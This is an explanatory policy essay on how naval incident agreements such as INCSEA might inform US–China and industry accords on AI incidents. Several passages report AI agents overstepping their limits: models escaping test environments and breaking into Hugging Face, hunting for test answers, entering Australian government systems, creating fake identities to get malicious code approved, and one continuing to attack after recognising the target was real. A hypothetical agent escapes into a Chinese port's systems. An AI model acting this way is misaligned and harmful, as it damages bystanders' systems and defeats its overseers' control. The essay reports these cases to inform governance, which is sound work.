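Officers met in Hawaii in May 2026 and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. In Shanghai they reviewed how both sides had applied the 2014 rules over the past year and agreed on subjects for 2027. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026) quotes China's navy as calling the discussions "candid, practical and constructive", but the navy gave no details of any incident. A separate group on crisis communication met in Washington at the start of November. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) links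 the meetings to the understanding between Xi and President Trump, who were meeting in Shenzhen the week of the Shanghai talks.

The US Navy appears to meet regularly with the Chinese, whose rules are voluntary, but not with the Russians, whose agreement requires regular meetings. The reasons are most likely political. Washington and Beijing are currently trying to improve relations, whereas Russia's war in Ukraine disrupted military contacts with Moscow.

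Regular meetings have not ended the disputes at sea. In October 2026 an American warship entered disputed waters in the South China Sea for the first time in more than a year, and Chinese ships tracked it, according to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. CNA's *China, Philippines trade accusations over South China Sea aircraft encounter* (2026) reports that the Philippines accused a Chinese fighter that month of repeatedly flying close to one of its patrol planes, while China said the patrol plane had illegally entered Chinese airspace. Both countries' navies endorsed CUES in 2014, but the code covers conduct during encounters and does not settle whose airspace it is.

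### Conditions for an agreement that lasts

The Soviet and Chinese cases, together with the smaller agreements, support some explanations much better than others:

| Condition | Support in the evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Each side accepts that the other may operate where they meet | Well supported. INCSEA did not prevent the Black Sea collisions of 1988, and most trouble with China occurs where Beijing rejects American surveillance. |
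| Political leaders want fewer incidents and let the talks continue | Well supported. Politics ended or interrupted the Middle Eastern and South Asian efforts and stopped talks with both Moscow and Beijing. |
| Both sides do what the rules make safer | Partly supported. It fits the Soviet case, but China's own surveillance has grown without making it accept America's. |
| Both sides fear that an incident could escalate | Partly supported. It fits the contrast between Moscow and Beijing, but there is little direct evidence of Soviet thinking. |
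| Officers discuss complaints regularly and in private | Partly supported. American participants credit it for Soviet restraint, but private talks with China have achieved less. |
| The rules cover everyone who carries out the harassment | Rests on a single case, China's use of civilian vessels in 2009. |
| The agreement raises the standing of the service that has to keep it | Rests on a single case, the Soviet navy, and mostly on the word of American officers. |

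## Proposals for similar agreements between governments on AI

Some proposals inspired by INCSEA would extend the naval rules to drones and other uncrewed craft. Others would apply INCSEA's method, regular talks between specialists about particular incidents, to AI systems in general. By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents, but had published no rules about what an AI system or its operator may do.

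### Uncrewed ships and aircraft

On 14 March 2023, two Russian fighters harassed an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea. According to the US military, the pilots dumped fuel on the drone and one of the jets hit its propeller, so its operators had to bring it down in the sea. Russia denied any contact. INCSEA requires pilots to show "caution and prudence" towards the other side's aircraft, but Article I covers only manned aircraft, so this duty did not apply to the Reaper.

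A pilot may take risks near a drone that he would not take near a crewed plane, because nobody is aboard the drone. That probably makes harassment of drones more common but less likely to start a fight. A drone that dives at a destroyer is more worrying, and INCSEA's ban on simulated attacks from the air applies only to crewed aircraft. An uncrewed patrol boat also arguably falls outside the agreement, which defines a warship partly by its commissioned commander and its crew under naval discipline.

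In a 2021 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modeled on INCSEA but concerned mainly with machines that choose their own actions. A captain can usually guess what an opposing captain is trying to do, but an autonomous boat may do something its own navy never intended, and the other navy has no way of knowing it was unintended. Horowitz and Scharre also suggested marking autonomous craft and keeping them out of certain areas.

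Such rules would have to cover how uncrewed boats respond to signals like INCSEA's. MH1, a request not to cross ahead, is useless if nobody aboard can read a flag. An uncrewed boat would need software that recognises the code, or an operator ashore who answers for it by radio. A contact rule like the one in the British–Russian protocol of 2021 could require an operator to be reachable whenever another ship comes within a set distance. The two navies would also have to agree on what a boat does when it loses contact with its operator, such as stopping or holding its course, so that the other captain knows what to expect.

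Washington and Moscow could change the definitions fairly easily, since they amended INCSEA by exchanging diplomatic notes in 1997 and 1998. The obstacle is political, because the two navies appear to have held no review since 2021. In other ways, uncrewed craft suit INCSEA's approach quite well, because navies own them and the two sides encounter them in waters and airspace open to both. By contrast, AI agents, which carry out long computer tasks on their own, have no hull numbers, and private companies usually run them.

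### Three plans for talks about AI in general

*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, is the plan that borrows most openly from naval practice. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published it in 2026. Under the plan, officials from both countries would agree on definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents, and routinely exchange information about risks, incidents and their domestic rules. They would also agree on how one side notifies the other of an incident, and meet afterwards to review what had happened.

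Appointed representatives would lead a coordinating group, with subgroups for military and civilian matters. The subgroups would include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. Existing defence channels would deal with military AI in the physical world. The two governments would set this up in phases.

Godek and Elmgren adapt the format of the MMCA talks between the American and Chinese militaries. They think such dialogues last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in attending. Those conditions do seem to keep the two sides meeting, but the MMCA talks did not stop the harassment at sea, and after the 2001 Hainan collision the two sides wanted to discuss different things. AI talks could easily split in the same way, with the Americans raising the behaviour of models and the Chinese raising export controls on chips.

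The plan's four functions include no rules of conduct, which are also the main thing missing from the MMCA. In October 1973, Admiral Murphy could ask the Soviet squadron to stop aiming its guns at his ships because both governments had promised not to do that. An official who used the proposed dialogue to complain about an AI agent would have no such promise to cite, although agreed definitions might be a first step towards one.

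Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a smaller measure, a voluntary line for sharing urgent technical facts about malfunctions, stolen models, misuse by criminals or terrorists, and AI systems that escape control. They argue that the existing lines are too slow and too political. A call on the telephone link between the two defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice. China did not answer American calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline after the 1999 bombing of its embassy in Belgrade or after the Hainan collision.

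One proposal calls for civilian agencies to run the channel, on the grounds that political quarrels disrupt military contacts more easily. INCSEA is a partial counterexample, since its reviews continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan when many other contacts with Moscow did not. But China's cancellation of meetings under the US–China Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) in 2022, over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, supports the argument. It is also a reason for caution about using the MMCA as a template.

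Elmgren and Koh's definition of an incident may be too narrow, because it covers only events that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response. The US and Soviet navies spent much of their time discussing near misses and threatening gestures, which let them correct dangerous habits before anyone was killed. But Elmgren and Koh also want routine exchanges to keep the channel working, and officials could perhaps discuss smaller events then.

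In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, published by the Brookings Institution, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) make a more modest proposal. Technical experts from US and Chinese government agencies would meet often to compare how they test models before release and how they reduce the dangers they find. They would start with cyberattacks; biological, chemical and nuclear weapons; and errors that could wreck critical infrastructure. The two sides would not trade concessions.

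MacCarthy and Schonander cite as a precedent the 2024 affirmation by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government already favoured that policy for its own reasons, so they only had to negotiate when and how to announce it. MacCarthy and Schonander think that agreed limits on AI, or even a crisis mechanism with red lines, would be too ambitious until the two governments trust each other more.

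INCSEA's history gives some reason to doubt that order of events. The two navies did not trust each other much in 1971, but they negotiated specific obligations anyway. Relations between delegates became friendlier later, at reviews where each side had to answer for what its ships had done. Experts who only compare testing methods will not have to explain any failures, though they may get to know each other well.

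### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival of official talks to 7 April 2026, when the American developer Anthropic announced that it would not publicly release its model Claude Mythos, which had found previously unknown flaws in software. President Trump visited Beijing the next month. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that he and Xi had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

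Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the talks produced a proposal for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Xi arrived in Washington three days later for a state visit, and both governments published lists of results when it ended.

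Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on AI. The two governments agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and to establish a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House used almost the same words but wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The two militaries separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication.

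Neither government gave much detail about the channel. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. On 10 November Bessent spoke of alerts about "serious incidents" and said he expected the two sides to share ways of testing models before release. He said the aim was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump agreed to the alert system but was reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. A week after Bessent's speech, the public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but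 Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Just before the meeting, Washington tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China. Bessent then told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is broader than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer, and neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Compliance would also be harder to observe than under the 1972 agreement, because a sailor can see a gun swing towards his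 ship, but nobody outside a command post can see whether an officer considered an AI system's advice or just approved it.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, identify seven features that distinguish one reporting system from another. They include who reports to whom, which events count, whether anyone enforces reporting, and what happens afterwards. On those points the September channel is still mostly blank:

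| Question | INCSEA | Elmgren and Koh's proposal | The September 2026 channel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who reports, and to whom? | Crews to their own navy, which can tell the other navy's attaché | Host agencies in one government to those in the other | Governments to each other; no agencies named |
| Which events count? | Possible breaches of the rules, including near misses | Dangers to life or property that need an urgent, large-scale response | "Serious incidents", with no public definition |
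| Is reporting compulsory? | Yes for American crews, under Navy orders | No | No public answer |
| What happens afterwards? | The two navies can discuss the case at the annual review | No binding consequence | No public answer |

Wang Zichen, an analyst at a Beijing think tank, sees the emphasis on working-level contacts as an effort to make relations less dependent on the two leaders (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). So far, however, nearly every step on AI has come from a summit or the preparations for one. Signing INCSEA also took a summit, but its negotiators had already written the rules by then.

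### Who would sit at the table

Trade officials are running the US–Chinese talks on AI. Fudan University, citing Reuters, says the two trade teams coordinate AI issues because they already meet often and have a fairly stable channel. It therefore expects the dialogue to lean towards trade questions such as export controls. The September talks on AI were part of wider economic and trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). By contrast, the American delegation to the 1971 talks on incidents at sea came largely from the navy, whose ships were involved in the collisions.

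The nearest American equivalent would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. According to Elmgren and Koh, it is the government's main point of contact with AI developers and has agreements with the major ones to test models before release. It is also supposed to write standards for responding to AI incidents. But testing by agreement gives CAISI little power to give companies orders. When the US government wanted to stop foreigners from using two Anthropic models in June 2026, it issued an export control order.

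Britain's AI Security Institute has strong technical staff and tests advanced models, but it has relied on companies to give it access voluntarily. The institute can also be a party to an incident as well as an investigator. During one of its security tests in 2026, an Anthropic model created fake identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. If those people had been in China, the institute would have been like a navy whose own ship had caused an incident.

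China's closest counterpart to CAISI and the British institute is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which issues AI regulations and oversees security assessments of models before release. It therefore has more authority over companies than they do. It is also both a state body and an organ of the Communist Party. Elmgren and Koh value its closeness to the leadership because an urgent message would pass through few layers of officials. The same closeness might make American testers uncomfortable describing a model's weaknesses to it.

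Chinese diplomats could lead instead. Sun Xiaobo, who co-chaired China's AI dialogue with Britain, heads the foreign ministry's arms control department. The ministry lacks technical expertise, so Elmgren and Koh suggest pairing it with the Cyberspace Administration, and the State Department with CAISI. They point to the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, where the director is a State Department official and the deputy is usually a military officer. In an AI version, the deputy would come from CAISI.

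Pairing would give both delegations people who understand the technology, but the agencies would not be true counterparts. The two navies did the same job, and each could give orders to its own captains. CAISI and the British institute mainly test what companies build, while the Cyberspace Administration regulates companies. An American official could promise to pass on a complaint to a developer, but not that the developer would change its behaviour.

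### A hypothetical break-in

News of an AI incident can travel slowly even between friendly countries. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into four Australian government systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it reached non-public files. OpenAI says it discovered this in mid-August, while reviewing earlier tests and training. On 10 September it emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, where staff read the message the next day. They told Australia's cyber intelligence agency on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. OpenAI has since admitted it should have shared its early findings sooner.

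Suppose an American developer is testing an agent in California. The agent gets out of its test environment and breaks into the booking system of a port company in Ningbo, where it copies some files but changes nothing.

The port's technicians may notice an odd login from a rented server, possibly in a third country. If they don't, the first person to find out will be whoever reads the agent's logs in California, perhaps weeks later. In most of the naval incidents, both crews saw what happened and knew whose ship was opposite. In Ningbo, nobody knows that the intruder is an AI agent or who runs it, so the port has nobody to ask to stop and no equivalent of the MH1 signal.

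If the developer finds out first, it has to decide whom to tell, whereas an American captain's orders require him to report at once to his own headquarters. Elmgren and Koh admit that domestic systems for reporting AI incidents are underdeveloped in both countries. A company might well consult its lawyers before disclosing a break-in in China. If the port finds out first, it can tell the Chinese authorities, but they will have only a network address, not a name.

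If the developer does call CAISI, under Elmgren and Koh's arrangement CAISI would give the facts to the State Department. The State Department would then alert the Chinese foreign ministry, which would bring in the Cyberspace Administration. The message should contain the time of the break-in, the addresses the agent used and the systems it entered. The port will most urgently want to know whether the agent is still running and how to keep it out. It is not publicly known whom CAISI should call under the channel the governments agreed on in September, or whether CAISI would be involved at all.

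The two sides could then compare evidence. The developer could share the agent's login times and a list of the files it opened, and the port could check these against its own records. A match would be fairly convincing because neither side could easily fabricate one alone. But the developer would not want to hand over the agent's full record of its commands and reasoning, which could teach readers how to break into similar systems, and the port would not want to hand over a copy of its server. The best evidence of a break-in would reveal sensitive information about both sides, whereas a US Navy ship can film a Russian frigate crossing its bow without revealing much about itself.

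Chinese investigators would also ask whether the test was a cover story. American intelligence services could use the same model to break into the same port on purpose, and the logs might look identical. The two navies often argued about whether a manoeuvre was deliberate, but they accepted that their ships would spy on each other on the high seas. No government accepts foreign spies breaking into its ports' computers, even if its own spies do the same abroad.

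For that reason, the 1989 Dangerous Military Activities Agreement may be a better model for this case than INCSEA. It includes a procedure for troops and aircrews who stray across a border. A similar rule for AI might require an agent's operator to identify itself, stop the agent, disclose what the agent took and delete the copies. The comparison is limited because Soviet officers could see a lost American helicopter and question its crew, while a government may not be able to do the same with an AI agent.

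At a later review, the officials could examine why the agent escaped. They might agree that developers should run such tests without an internet connection, much as the US Navy changed how its fighters joined up with Soviet bombers. But while a navy can discipline its own captain, CAISI could only explain what the company had done, and any punishment would be up to the company, prosecutors or the courts.

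An attack on an American target using a Chinese model would be harder to handle than the reverse. MacCarthy and Schonander note that almost all Chinese models are open-source, so anyone can download and modify them without the developer's knowledge. If a stranger used one on a rented server to hack an American hospital, the Chinese developer would have no logs, and the Cyberspace Administration could truthfully reply that it knew nothing about the attack. INCSEA offers no guidance for such a case because it has no procedure for ships outside a navy's control.

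### Cheating, secrecy and the wrong delegates

The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours limited regulation, has objected that governments could break an AI accord in secret. The Soviet Union did this with the Biological Weapons Convention, which it signed in April 1972, the same spring as INCSEA. It then ran a large secret weapons programme for years. INCSEA avoided this problem by regulating only what ships and aircraft did in front of each other.

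An AI accord could likewise leave out what developers do in their laboratories and cover only incidents that affect the other country. This partly answers the objection, but the Australian case shows that a victim may not notice even these incidents. As its supporters can point out, a notification channel is voluntary and costs little, so neither side loses much if the other stays silent. But because it is voluntary, it is least useful when a government has something to hide.

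Secrecy also discourages honest reporting. Describing an incident can reveal what a model can do, and Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former American officials argue talks would serve US security by giving Washington insight into China's progress, risks and vulnerabilities. That argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Beijing a reason to withhold information. Admiral Weinel probably took the wiser approach when he banned intelligence gathering at the first INCSEA review.

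Elmgren and Koh avoid the problem of uncertain attribution by limiting their channel to technical facts and leaving clearly hostile acts by governments to other bodies. But someone must decide which kind of incident it is before using the channel, and in the first hours nobody may know. The limit works best when a government reports an agent run from its own country, since the admission settles who was responsible. Soviet admirals sometimes admitted faults at the INCSEA reviews, but they usually faced film or witnesses. A government that suspects its agent left no trace has less reason to be frank.

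Elmgren and Koh also expect Americans to worry that Beijing will demand concessions for taking part. They reply that neither side can use the channel as leverage if both fear the same accidents. There is some evidence that both do. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi has described "technological loss of control" as a concern. But even after losing a pilot in the Hainan collision, China used the meetings afterwards to object to American surveillance.

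The United States and China chose their delegates badly when they met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. The discussion drifted into politics and trade, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. They feared the same problem in 2026, when there were rumours that Beijing might send Cai Qi, one of the Communist Party's most senior leaders. They recommend that each side send both senior officials and people who understand the models.

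The INCSEA delegations had both authority and technical expertise, and the Soviet delegates who returned each year could remember earlier cases and promises. Trade negotiators can bring authority to the AI talks, but they will need engineers with them, preferably the same ones each time.

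## Whether AI developers could make such an agreement among themselves

AI developers could probably agree on how to test dangerous AI agents and what to do when one escapes. They employ the engineers that a government delegation may lack, and several AI incidents in 2026 gave them specific failures to discuss. Checking whether a rival was keeping its promises would be much harder, and they could not impose their rules on a company that did not join.

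The idea goes back at least to 2023, when OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, held a workshop on confidence-building measures. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023) mentions the rules for rival navies on the high seas as a precedent. It proposes hotlines, shared incident reports and joint testing, which either companies or governments could set up. Its co-authors included employees of Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' AI models and datasets.

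The participants thought that companies could start sharing incidents through an informal meeting. But they could not settle which behaviour would count as an incident, why a company would take part, or how it could report accurately without exposing trade secrets and users' data. They left out cyber risks because lawyers and diplomats were already discussing them elsewhere. Three years later, AI incidents involving computer break-ins, including one at Hugging Face, made the question urgent.

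### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, according to the disclosure listed in the AI Incident Database. The following week, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) identified the intruders as its own models. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks and had made them less likely to refuse such tasks. The models escaped an isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. OpenAI's security staff noticed unusual activity, but Hugging Face had already begun to contain the break-in when the two companies made contact. OpenAI admitted in August that it could have reacted sooner (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

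The news led Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, found among 141,006 test runs, in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company, Irregular, had left them connected. Although the earliest cases dated from April, neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

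That search missed a fourth case, from January. According to The National CIO Review's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident*, investigators had left out some test sessions and did not identify them until August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

The British AI Security Institute ran the July test in which an Anthropic model created fake identities. An accord among developers would have to settle whether Anthropic is responsible for its model when another organization is in charge of it. INCSEA settles the equivalent question for navies, since American units must follow its rules even under NATO command.

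A dangerous manoeuvre at sea can cause a collision or look like an attack. The break-ins likewise looked like attacks to anyone who noticed them, whatever the developers had intended. A rule against break-ins alone would come too late, because a developer whose agent breaks in has already lost control of it. A more useful rule would cover how developers test an agent's ability to attack, just as INCSEA regulates how crews test their guns.

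The 2026 cases suggest several rules with rough counterparts in INCSEA:

| INCSEA's rule | A possible rule for developers | Who could detect a breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep weapons from pointing at the other side during tests | Confirm that an agent cannot reach the internet before testing its ability to attack | Usually only the developer and its testing partner |
| Warn mariners before dangerous exercises | Tell other developers and large hosting companies which network addresses a test will use | Anyone who traces an intrusion to an address that was not on the list |
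| Answer the other ship's signals | Keep someone on duty who can stop an agent when an outsider complains | The victim, if it can find out whom to call |
| Report incidents to headquarters quickly | Tell each victim within a fixed number of days | The victim, once it learns of the break-in |

The rule on internet access would probably have prevented the three cases that Anthropic disclosed in July. It might not have stopped OpenAI's models, which escaped through a previously unknown software flaw. A deadline for telling victims would be easier to enforce. Anthropic contacted the organisations three days after identifying all three cases, whereas OpenAI waited about four weeks before emailing the Australian government about the June break-in there.

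None of the known victims was a direct rival of OpenAI or Anthropic. Hugging Face came closest, but it mainly hosts other people's work. A developers' accord would therefore mostly protect bystanders, which makes it more like the 1973 protocol on merchant ships than the original agreement. Those bystanders would not attend the reviews, so someone else would have to raise their complaints.

### What developers already do together

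Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft set up the Frontier Model Forum to work on safety and industry standards. In 2025, its members agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced models. They share this information privately, so outsiders cannot judge how much each company reports, and no regulator requires them to report anything.

OpenAI and Anthropic went further in the summer of 2025, when each tested the other's models for safety. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) notes that the tests covered publicly available models and that both companies published their findings. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic found one OpenAI model, o3, better aligned with safety goals than Anthropic's own models. Two other OpenAI models did worse in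 simulated misuse. Few companies let a competitor look for their faults and publish them, as these two did. But neither promised to repeat the tests or to fix what the other found. Tests of public models would also have missed some of the agents involved in the 2026 break-ins, because OpenAI and Anthropic were each using at least one unreleased model.

Their joint statement of 5 December 2026 concerned a more sensitive discovery. The two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to make public and when. They disclosed that the weaknesses exist but not how they found them, and they do not say whether they showed each other their findings. Both promised to move their own systems to newer cryptography by the first half of 2027 and to stop their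 models from helping with new attacks. Each company made these promises to the public, and neither can hold the other to them.

Other joint efforts have been broader and vaguer. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies signed a letter calling for "collective action" on AI-enabled cyberattacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). On 29 September, six American companies signed an accord with the White House that commits them to independent audits and stronger internal controls, but *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports it as part of a decision to stick with self-regulation.

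The most ambitious plan is for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies want to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. According to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, it would write rules for reporting safety incidents, accredit auditors and spell out how companies should keep their earlier voluntary promises. Its planners want it to have more power than the Frontier Model Forum. A person who has worked with the forum doubted that a new organisation would solve much, since companies and politicians sometimes create one simply to answer public concern.

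*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies modeled their planned standards authority on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine brokers or expel them from the industry, but it has that power because federal law requires most brokers to belong to such a body, and a government commission supervises it. Without a similar law, a company that disliked a ruling by the new authority could leave and carry on as before.

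### How far developers resemble navies

Navies have firmer command over their units than AI developers have over their agents, and a naval officer who aims a gun at a Russian frigate knows that the frigate is real. Anthropic could stop all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious records, much as an admiral can recall his ships, but it could not rely on the agents to behave well. One of its models recognised that it was attacking a real company and continued. Another considered the possibility, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. The newest model stopped when it realised that its target was real. SecurityWeek reports that in the January case the model never questioned whether it had permission.

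Developers also see very little of one another's conduct. Both crews usually witness a close pass at sea, so each navy can bring its own film to the annual review. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, other AI executives had to ask publicly for details of how the models had escaped. If OpenAI's account had been misleading, they would have had nothing to check it against.

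Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a partial remedy. In September he committed his company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with desks and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said his company would do the same. INCSEA offers no precedent for this, but the 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear weapons does. It let each side keep inspectors around the clock at certain sites of the other, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). Unlike those inspectors, who worked for the other side, AI evaluators would work for neither company. This should make trade secrets easier to protect, but each company would have to trust the evaluators' judgment of its rival.

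The two navies were about equally exposed to harm, since a collision could kill sailors on either ship, whereas AI developers' mistakes have mostly hurt other organisations. Developers do share the risk that an accident at one company may bring public anger or new laws down on all of them. This gives each company a reason to want its rivals to be careful, but also a reason to keep quiet about its own accidents, particularly when it is about to sell shares or release a model. Navies face some of the same temptation, but a company that admits a mistake can also lose customers to its rivals.

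AI developers lack the government authority that the navies had. Warner and Gorshkov signed INCSEA on behalf of two states, which then had to make their captains obey it. A company can discipline its own staff and shut down its own models, but it cannot promise that its government's intelligence agencies won't use those models in an attack. The White House has encouraged the companies but given them no legal power. It told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before it would step in further, according to 李's article.

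AI developers resemble navies most in their professional culture. Their security engineers generally tell a software maker about a flaw before publishing it, and many try to investigate accidents without assigning blame. OpenAI helped Hugging Face write its account of the July break-in. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, agreed to examine OpenAI's incident and was discussing a review with Anthropic, so it may come to know both companies' failures well.

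Commercial rivalry still affects how openly the engineers can speak. Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing its report, then listed how its own incidents differed, nearly always in ways that flattered Anthropic. It said, for example, that it had found its cases through its own review and that its models had not needed to break out of anything. These points may be fair, but a company makes them because customers and politicians are reading. Naval officers could admit more at the annual review because the talks were private. Developers could hold similar private talks, provided they still told victims and the public about serious break-ins.

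### Competition law and trade secrets

American competition law restricts agreements between rivals that limit competition. Exchanging reports of break-ins should carry little legal risk, since it does not raise prices or keep products off the market, but an agreement to delay new models could do both. Companies might also harm competition indirectly by writing safety standards that only the largest developers could afford to meet.

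OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company saw no need for an antitrust exemption to work with Anthropic and Google on safety. He cited airlines, which cooperate on safety while competing for passengers. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) also describes a bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that would give developers a narrow exemption to share information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control of AI systems, and attempts by Chinese companies to take their data. Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reports that senators had secured a similar exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026. In mid-September, however, Congress seemed unlikely to pass any AI proposal before the end of the year.

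Lehane is probably right about sharing incident reports, but the bill could still help, because a cautious company lawyer may block a useful conversation if its legality is even slightly uncertain. The bill's exemption would not obviously cover an agreement to release models more slowly, which is what companies would most need it for.

Trade secrets are a harder problem. Shoker and colleagues suggest protecting them by removing names from reports, signing confidentiality agreements or sending reports to a trusted third party. They also argue that companies can share safety research without disclosing how they make their models more capable. That works for much research but less well for break-ins, because explaining how an agent got out of a test environment also reveals how skilled it is at attacking. A third party such as METR could examine the full record and tell the other companies only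 what they need to change. Victims also have secrets, and Anthropic planned to release an edited record of only one of its three cases, partly to protect the organisations involved.

### The developers who would be missing

Meta signed the White House accord, but it and many developers of openly released models will probably be outside the new standards authority's first round of evaluations. The authority could cover them later if their models became capable enough. Critics quoted in 李's article worry that the authority will shut these developers out of writing the standards. An earlier White House plan for a joint public and private regulator stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, approves of the White House accord as a step towards self-regulation but thinks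 it leaves other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered.

Under an accord, the developer of an open model could still agree to test it carefully before release. Afterwards, the developer cannot monitor it, withdraw it or identify everyone who uses it. However, leaving these developers out could deprive a review of useful experience. Hugging Face, for example, used its own open-source models to investigate the July break-in.

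Chinese developers are absent from the 2025 tests, the White House accord, the December statement and the plans for a standards authority. The Banks–Schiff bill treats Chinese companies as a shared threat. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged in December that American companies are not the only ones doing this research. An American accord could make American tests safer, but it would do nothing about an agent that escaped from a laboratory in China. It would be easier to arrange than INCSEA was, but unlike INCSEA it would not address a rivalry between states.

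Chinese and American companies could in principle exchange technical warnings before their governments reach any further agreement. But each company would need to be sure that its own government allowed the contact, and the American companies would be dealing with competitors they accuse of taking their data. The two governments agreed in September on a channel for AI incidents, which might be safer to use once they decide who will run it.

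### Slowing development is a different kind of agreement

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced AI systems. Altman and Elon Musk, the head of SpaceXAI, soon supported him. Amodei compared the idea to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles, which are a better comparison than INCSEA. The United States and the Soviet Union signed both kinds of agreement at the Moscow summit of May 1972, but only the missile agreements limited what either side could build.

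Amodei ranks possible international agreements by difficulty. He thinks governments could most easily ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI systems that can develop improved versions of themselves would be hardest. He argues that a country would lose little by slowing from extremely fast to merely fast progress, and could gain a lot of safety.

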